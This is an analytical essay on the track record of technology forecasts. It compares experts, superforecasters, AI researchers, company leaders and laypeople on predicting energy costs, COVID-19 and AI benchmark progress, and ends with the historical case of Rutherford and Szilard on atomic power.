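Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. He attributes the difference to the steady trends computing already had in 1967. Components were getting cheaper and more powerful every year, so a forecaster could estimate when an application would become affordable. AI scaling laws depend on the same kind of regularity.

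According to Albright, the forecasts covered nine fields, an average of about eleven each, so luck could account for some of the gap. Kahn was a military strategist writing about everything from medicine to materials, so the exercise is better evidence of which technologies are predictable than of whether the people who build them predict them best.

A study of energy costs comes closer to testing the builders. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took past forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost and compared them with actual costs in 2019. Some came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for estimates and ranges. The others came from simple formulas. One of these, a version of Moore's law, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. Another, Wright's law,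 links cost to the total amount ever produced:

cost = starting cost × (total production ÷ starting production)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, costs fall by a fifth each time total production doubles. Anyone with a price list and production figures can estimate b without knowing how a solar panel works.

*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, compares experts' cost forecasts for six technologies with forecasts from formulas. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead. The researchers warn against concluding from so few technologies, all in one sector, that formulas are usually more accurate.

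Both the experts and the formulas were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies, even though people often suspect insiders of exaggerating how fast their technology will improve. Wind power costs also fell much faster after 2015 than a panel had predicted that year, and when researchers asked again in 2020, the forecast for 2050 was 50% lower, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050*.

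Experts do better when researchers ask them about a technology's design instead of its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation needed customising, which experts can judge reliably. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

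Even a steady trend gives less precise forecasts further into the future. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) used three decades of prices to forecast the cost of solar electricity. It forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, so the top of the range was four times the bottom. For 2030 it forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top was more than 27 times the bottom.

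### Experts and the public in a pandemic

Few of these studies compare specialists with ordinary people. One that does is *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021). Its survey, run in April 2020, covered 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public. Everyone answered four questions about the end of the year. The table gives the median answers, with a separate column for the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

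| Question | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts were closer on every question. They also judged their own uncertainty better, though still poorly. The researchers asked for ranges with a 75% chance of containing the answer, so well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, the numerate laypeople's 0.7 and the whole public's 0.5.

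The experts had their clearest lead on the death rates among infected people. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known the early published estimates, in which case they were recalling a figure more than forecasting. The number of deaths was harder to look up because it depended on lockdowns that governments hadn't yet decided on. The experts' forecasts of that number were typically wrong by a factor of 2.5, and the numerate laypeople's by a factor of 3.3. The difference was statistically significant on one of the study's two tests and narrowly missed significance on the other.

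The experts were also volunteers from social media, and most weren't epidemiologists. But specialists with more relevant expertise had trouble too. In mid-March 2020, 18 American experts in modelling infectious diseases predicted how many cases the country would have reported by 29 March, less than two weeks later. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061. Even a two-week forecast is difficult when cases double every few days and testing is expanding.

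Practised forecasters without specialist training sometimes predict as well as specialists. Recchia and colleagues note that a crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus appears to have beaten disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But in May 2020, the experts' median forecast of American deaths that year was more accurate than the crowd's.

The type of question mattered even within the pandemic. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) describes two studies in which people tended to beat mathematical models at predicting COVID-19 cases, while the combined models beat people at predicting deaths. Counting only the self-declared experts didn't change this. This is likely because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which makes them easier to model, whereas new cases depend on what people and governments do next.

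### Does status help?

An outsider who consults experts has to choose among them, and the obvious choice is the most eminent. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether more eminent experts perform better. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, ecology and quarantine. The participants introduced themselves briefly and rated how well they expected everyone in the room to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions in their field, discussed their answers and answered again.

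The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But those ratings were poor predictors of who would be accurate. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none of the twelve figures was statistically significant.

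Status may still be of some use as a guide to accuracy. Nine of the twelve figures were negative, meaning that respected people made smaller errors. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest real advantage. Everyone also had some relevant background, so the study can't show whether experts forecast better than the public.

Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. Afterwards, the group's average answer was usually about as good as the one its most respected member had given before the discussion, or better. That comparison is slightly unfair to the respected member, who answered without the benefit of the discussion.

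Later studies mostly agree. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or employer among 76 people answering questions about the Great Barrier Reef, though those who had published were better calibrated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), participants predicted whether published findings would hold up when the research was repeated. Education, publications and experience didn't predict accuracy, but numeracy did to some extent. The more accurate participants were more likely to mention that a claim was outside their expertise, which supports Klein's view that people with real skill know its limits.

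Knowing a subject closely can make people too hopeful about it. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017) found that researchers were more optimistic about studies in their own area than about others. Their Brier scores were also slightly worse for studies in their own area, at 0.61 compared with 0.52, though the difference could be due to chance. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering "50%".

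### Mizrahi's argument

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that people should not treat an expert's belief in a claim as evidence that it is true. He first made the case in 2013 and restates it in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He says expert judgements are evidence only if they are reliable, and experiments show that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, and often do no better than chance. His argument applies when the listener has only the expert's opinion to go on, because anyone who can see the expert's reasons could judge those instead.

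Mizrahi also rejects the argument that experts deserve trust because they are less biased. Experienced police drivers overrate their driving about as much as novices do. Programmers at every level tend to choose tests that support what they already believe about their software. Judges' decisions can be skewed by anchoring, the pull of the first number a person hears.

The COVID-19 survey is hard to reconcile with the claim about novices. Uncertainty was great in April 2020, yet the experts' median estimate of infections was sixteen times the public's and far closer to the truth. Experts also do well in many other jobs. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and astronomers, but poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Performance varies too much among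 these professions for an average to describe any of them.

Some of the most damaging evidence about experts compares them with formulas, but experts who do worse than a formula may still do much better than novices. Kahneman and Klein mention an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which formulas beat the professionals in about half the studies and did worse in only eight.

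The evidence on bias has a similar gap, because two people can share a bias and still differ in accuracy if one starts with better information. To avoid picking convenient examples, Mizrahi searched a database for articles containing the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment". That search finds studies by people who were looking for bias, and would miss a paper that reported only that experts got more answers right.

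Mizrahi also sets a very high bar for evidence, asking whether anybody would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. A source too unreliable to depend on alone can still provide some evidence. If an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 55% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 55 divided by 45, or about 1.2, which raises an outsider's confidence in the expert's answer from 50% to 55%. Ten such experts who independently gave the same answer would raise it to about 88%, though experts who read the same papers and talk to each other are rarely independent.

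A narrower version of his conclusion still holds. The title of expert is not enough to justify trust without some reason to think that experts in this field get this kind of question right.

### When knowledge helps

How regularly something changes seems to matter more to the accuracy of a forecast than how far ahead the forecast looks, although distant events usually have more chances to go off course. A 1980 forecast, which Muehlhauser quotes as an example of a precise one, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, an error of only about 4% over twenty years. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, and birth rates change slowly. The disease modellers missed by far more in under two weeks. The length of a forecast can therefore mislead outsiders, even though it is the easiest thing for them to check.

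No proper experiment has separated the effects of regularity, feedback and distance. Weather forecasters predict a consistent physical system over short periods and see results every morning, so it is hard to say which of these makes them good. But there is some evidence that feedback matters in its own right. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting contest run by US intelligence, produced very well-calibrated forecasts about world politics, a subject in which Tetlock's experts had struggled. Training and teamwork contributed, but most of the questions also covered only the next one to six months, so forecasters soon found out how they had done.

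Without that practice, an expert's range is usually too narrow. According to Recchia and colleagues, Lin and Bier analyzed about 5,000 ranges that experienced professionals had given on real problems in their own fields. The professionals were supposed to be 90% sure of each range, but in all 27 studies that Lin and Bier examined, the ranges contained the truth less than 90% of the time. An outsider who hears an engineer say that a product will be ready in two to three years should allow for a longer wait, unless that engineer has a record of being right about dates.

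The value of an insider's judgment also depends heavily on what the outsider asks. A battery engineer can say which part of a new cell is hardest to make, how the cell compares with the last fifty new cells, and whether a good test result was probably a fluke. Those answers would improve a forecast of the battery's cost in ten years, but the forecast should rest mostly on the price history of similar products.

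## How well have experts, forecasters and company leaders predicted AI progress?

People with technical knowledge ought to be well placed to forecast AI progress, because scores on standard tests have mostly followed trends and predictions can often be checked within a year or two. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, gave a similar reason for asking for their forecasts. It argued that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, and researchers could use similar trends in AI. Enough predictions have now come due to check how accurate they were.

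### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

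The tournament had 172 questions, some of them about the year 2100. By mid-2025, 38 had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the groups' accuracy on those. Four of the 38 answers were AI scores on difficult tests, and all four scores were higher than most participants had expected. The table uses figures from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, to show the probability each group had given to what happened.

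| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold standard in July 2025. If we treat each group's figure as a single forecast, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing about AI and said 50% would have scored 0.25. By this measure, both groups did very badly, and their scores were close.

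The Brier scores are close because both forecasts were far from the truth, but the likelihood ratio shows a bigger difference. The gold medal was about 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters' (8.6 ÷ 2.3). An outsider who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI should therefore have moved to odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, or a probability of about 79%.

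Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1, but those odds are far too high because the results share a cause, unexpectedly fast progress in large language models. They are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such lead. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the third percentile of participants.

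Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

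Participants also overestimated progress in green technology, the experts most of all. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, when the experts had predicted 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

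The experts may have understood AI better than the superforecasters, or they may simply have expected everything to move quickly. Someone who always expects fast progress will be right about a technology that takes off and wrong about one that doesn't, and the tournament's results fit that pattern fairly well. But the AI and climate specialists were presumably mostly different people, and specialists aren't always optimistic. In the studies of energy costs, they were too pessimistic about five of six technologies. Four related AI results and two climate results are too few to decide between the explanations.

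Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the errors in the AI forecasts, either. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100–180 million, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. That looks very low now that Anthropic alone spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure. A reader who checked the tournament's full report found that the experts' initial forecasts were much higher and that they lowered them after discussion, which probably made them less accurate on this question.

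The institute also compared people's short-run forecasting accuracy with their views about long-term dangers, and found correlations that were all close to zero. So far, then, an outsider can't use a good record of forecasting AI test results to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. The experts put the chance of Bostrom affirming this at 9%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

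### What AI researchers expected

If researchers have insight into AI, they should at least be able to predict which tasks it will master first. The longest record of their predictions comes from a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts began in 2016. She has led it four times, most recently in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

In the first round, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander later graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, usually by only a little. Their date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right. But as Planned Obsolescence points out, AI improved faster than they expected at language and more slowly at games and robotics.

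The predictions in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. The survey used the same questions and again defined an expert as someone who had published at one of two leading AI conferences. By the time Alexander wrote, nine of the milestones had happened, all earlier than the median prediction. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. The program Pluribus, for example, beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and achieved five more milestones, which the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away.

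They were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the tasks they expected it to master soonest and those it did master was only about 0.1 to 0.2. They expected the video game Angry Birds to come first, but AI still hadn't beaten the best human players when Alexander wrote.

Alexander suggests that many respondents just chose a number of years that sounded about right for a hard but solvable problem, and would have chosen much the same number in any year. Someone who always answers "six years" will seem accurate if the event happens six years after they first say it. The surveys were six years apart, but the typical predicted date moved back by only three years, so this probably explains some of the answers but not all of them.

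The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016, the median date researchers gave for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question was about every occupation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found framing effects in a similar 2019 survey, and warns that leading experts in a field don't necessarily make the best forecasts. Many of the respondents build vision systems or robot arms and may never have thought about the question before the survey.

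Practice seems to help people predict AI progress. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores a year ahead. They expected about 13% on MATH and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely. The best model got 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did, and believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress still. When he tried again a year later, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th, with the 50th being his central forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the same improvement among machine learning researchers generally, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Kahneman and Klein would expect quick, clear feedback to produce such improvement, although one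 professor's second attempt is thin evidence.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The researchers' biggest recorded forecasting error is in mathematics. In Grace's December 2024 survey, over 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

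*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. This conjecture about prime numbers is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and arguably the most famous problem in mathematics. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it alongside the Navier–Stokes problems, which concern the equations of fluid flow and were also solved in 2026. The median researcher's forecast, made less than two years earlier, was off by about 28 years.

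More recent and more specialised forecasts also underestimated the speed of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), another Forecasting Research Institute project, reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, who usually expects faster progress than most forecasters, gave only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

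Some forecasts are still open only because of their wording. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from just 17 forecasters was December 2035. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof may not count because Alpöge worked with the models, but it shows that AI has advanced further than most people expected.

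A few people did expect it. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast this kind of progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus did better with his prediction that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks on a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Quoting only one of these predictions could easily make either man look wise or foolish.

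### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely have recently made better predictions over short periods. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI developments in 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Their views on AI were much like those of the insiders who issue warnings. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

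| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
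| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, with one large miss on cybersecurity. The survey's timing helped them somewhat. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 then scored 24%, already more than the median forecaster had predicted for a year later. People who answered after that raised their forecasts. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the scores no more accurately than those who expected such machines later.

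The forecasters did less well at predicting dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates how much its models could help with various kinds of harm. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to people with only basic training. So even a group that worried a great deal about catastrophe underestimated a dangerous capability one year ahead. The group correctly expected the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy to rise from low to medium.

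Todd's review, published in October 2026, covers a longer period and more groups. It found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

The clearest case of AI progressing faster than forecast is FrontierMath, the math benchmark. Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, and 97% by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April.

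Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of the past year would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in score from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on the exponential part of the curve it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

He has a stake in the conclusion. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. A finding that almost everybody underestimated AI helps him answer them. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and AI progressed unusually fast during the 18 months he covered, which makes anyone who predicted fast progress look good. But he reports his own misses in detail, and anyone can look up the test scores.

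The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and then rapidly becoming much more capable than people. One of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been running at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. At those speeds, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months, which is a moderate error for a scenario that many people considered absurd.

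Since then the project's forecasters have changed their minds again. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. Now they all think it will probably happen in 2027. A lot of this new confidence depends on METR's estimate, which is rough. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

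### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. He doesn't provide a full count of their claims, which are often too vague to judge as right or wrong. Even one of the more precise claims can be hard to judge.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, which meant by September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated predictions, marks the claim false "in the relevant sense" and says the number of lines of code isn't a relevant measure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks it as missed. One reader commenting on *2025 in AI predictions* agreed that Amodei was probably wrong but thought the true figure might still be pretty high.

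Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the prediction had already come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Most people had taken it to cover programmers worldwide, and nobody had shown that it was true of them. Even where AI writes 90% of the lines, it may do less than 90% of the work, since a programmer may spend most of the day deciding what the program should do and checking it.

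By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The prediction looks too early by months for Anthropic and by an unknown amount for everyone else. How much the error matters depends on how people use the forecast. A forecast that came true a year late would still have been useful to a legislator who needs three years to pass a law, but not to a manager who stopped hiring programmers in the spring of 2025.

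*2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, which seems to contradict Todd. For example, Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Of five settled predictions, AI Forecast Ledger marked one as correct, which was about the Olympiad gold medal. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's claim about radiologists and Sam Altman's expectation that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

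Much of the disagreement comes from which predictions people collect. *2025 in AI predictions* focuses on striking short-term predictions and acknowledges that the people who make them tend to expect a lot from AI. Surveys also include the many people who expect little. Marking predictions as simply true or false adds to the disagreement because it ignores how close they came. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That was wrong, but much nearer the truth than the survey median of 2054.

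Leaders can also avoid ever being wrong by pushing back their predicted dates. A reader commenting on Todd's original article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, pointed out that Amodei had once predicted something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years, and was still saying two to three years 20 months later. But Amodei has also given firmer dates. At Davos in January 2025, he said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 (reported in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). That forecast can be fairly judged at the end of 2027.

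The leaders of AI companies don't all agree either. In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Most academics in the field appeared to agree with him, according to Fortune (2025), which cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Progress since then doesn't refute LeCun, because companies have changed how they train and run the models as well as making them bigger. But anyone who took his view to mean that progress was about to stall would have underestimated it, as the superforecasters did.

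### Capability and adoption

These predictions concern what AI can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that its effects on society are much harder to predict. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argue that a more capable model leads to benefit or harm only through a long series of steps. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, and people have to find uses for it and change how they work. Each step takes time and gives companies and governments a chance to alter the result.

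If they are right, people who build models have no special insight into adoption, because they have seen only the first step in the process. In 2021, for example, Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say it got the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded. Other people did no better. Many expected AI to be used to manipulate elections on a large scale, which hadn't happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, while few foresaw how many people would want AI companions.

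The argument is weaker when the builders are also the users. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade hospitals or banks to adopt its product, and its staff know better than anyone how far the automation has gone. *AI 2027* expects the largest effects to begin with this kind of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a self-improving AI system would face limits from the outside world that it couldn't remove by redesigning itself. Few people inside or outside AI companies have the experience to judge that reply.

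AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. This is hardly evidence for either side, because Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect by now, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected the same.

Spending on AI, however, has grown faster than almost anyone predicted. Epoch AI's forecasters expected more from AI than nearly anyone, but they predicted only about half the revenue that three leading companies were earning by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. People were also using AI for 5.7% of their work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had predicted 4%.

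Those numbers are compatible with a small effect on the economy. People have adopted AI quickly for a new product, but their use of it is still small compared with everything else they do. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so even if Americans had paid the entire $100 billion, that would be only about a third of 1% of output. Businesses may get more out of AI than they pay for it, but the return would have to be very large to show up clearly in GDP.

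### The people nobody has scored

Most of the experts in these studies aren't insiders at the leading AI companies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round of Grace's survey, covers people who publish AI research. Some of them work at those companies, but many are outsiders who have never seen an unreleased model. The Epoch AI sample was mostly junior, and the company leaders are a small, unusual group of insiders whose jobs involve speaking in public. The record therefore supports the view that technical people have predicted AI better than generalists, but it provides much less evidence about whether access to a company's secrets improves a forecast further.

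Journalists and legislators have hardly any record of predicting AI progress. Members of Congress seldom attach a date to what they expect from AI, let alone a probability. Among journalists, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* is an exception, having predicted in 2025 that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. The annual State of AI Report is the closest thing to a long record from outside commentators. Its writers graded 69 of their own predictions, giving half credit for partial successes, and scored 57%. They did better on the technology and its builders than on dealmakers and governments. They avoid safe predictions, so their score isn't comparable with one from a forecasting tournament.

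Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public could eventually fill part of the gap. In August 2026, before the Riemann proof, Sacher and colleagues recorded what both groups expected, much of it about 2030. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed Americans said 28%, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*.

The prediction that AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then will be harder to judge. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the Riemann proof doesn't settle it, and scientists may disagree for years about whether a discovery in biology or physics is good enough.

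Sacher and colleagues' model produced growth figures of 17.1% from the staff's answers and 5.4% from the public's, and these will be easier to check. If AI can do most of an Anthropic employee's job in 2030 and the US economy is still growing at 2% or 3% a year, the staff will have been right about the technology, but the model will have badly overestimated its effect on economic growth.

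## Who was right in the past about what a technology could do?

Nobody can check most forecasts about 2030 yet, so people who argue about AI often turn to older technologies whose outcomes are known. They can cite the newspaper that mocked a pioneer of rocketry as a reason to trust insiders, or the AI researchers who promised in the 1960s that machines would soon do all human work as a reason not to.

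Famous cases are a poor guide to how often each side is right, because people mostly remember predictions that were badly wrong and made by someone eminent. Physicists have correctly dismissed many perpetual-motion machines, but people rarely collect those predictions. If experts declared 1,000 inventions impossible and were right about 990 of them, a book of bad predictions would contain only the ten they got wrong. Estimating an error rate requires a list of predictions compiled before the outcomes were known, such as the one Albright scored. Famous cases can still show how capable people go wrong.

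### Rutherford and Szilard

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons at lithium and split its atoms. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more energy than the proton had carried. Newspapers predicted boundless power, but in September 1933 Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that the idea was "moonshine".

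He had good evidence. Only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the machine used nearly six million times as much energy as it released.

How wrong Rutherford was depends on what he said, and the reports differ. Badash and colleagues quote him as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. The report in the journal Nature, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), left out those limits. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealanders that experiments had proved hopes for atomic power to be moonshine. With the limits, the statement was reasonable, as the physics blog Backreaction (2011) argues, because Cockcroft and Walton's method was never going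 to produce useful power. But according to a note in the physicist Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), a 1939 biography also has Rutherford saying that commercial use was unlikely ever to come, a prediction that proved false.

He seems to have been less sure in private. Around 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. He also said in a 1936 lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could find a way to produce them using little energy. Other physicists were at least as doubtful. A newspaper reported in 1934 that Albert Einstein thought the effort fruitless, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

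Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who hadn't yet worked in nuclear physics, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. While crossing a street, he imagined an element whose atoms would each split after absorbing one neutron and release two. Those two neutrons would split two more atoms, which would release four, and so on. About 80 doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. No machine would have to supply the energy, so Rutherford's objection wouldn't apply.

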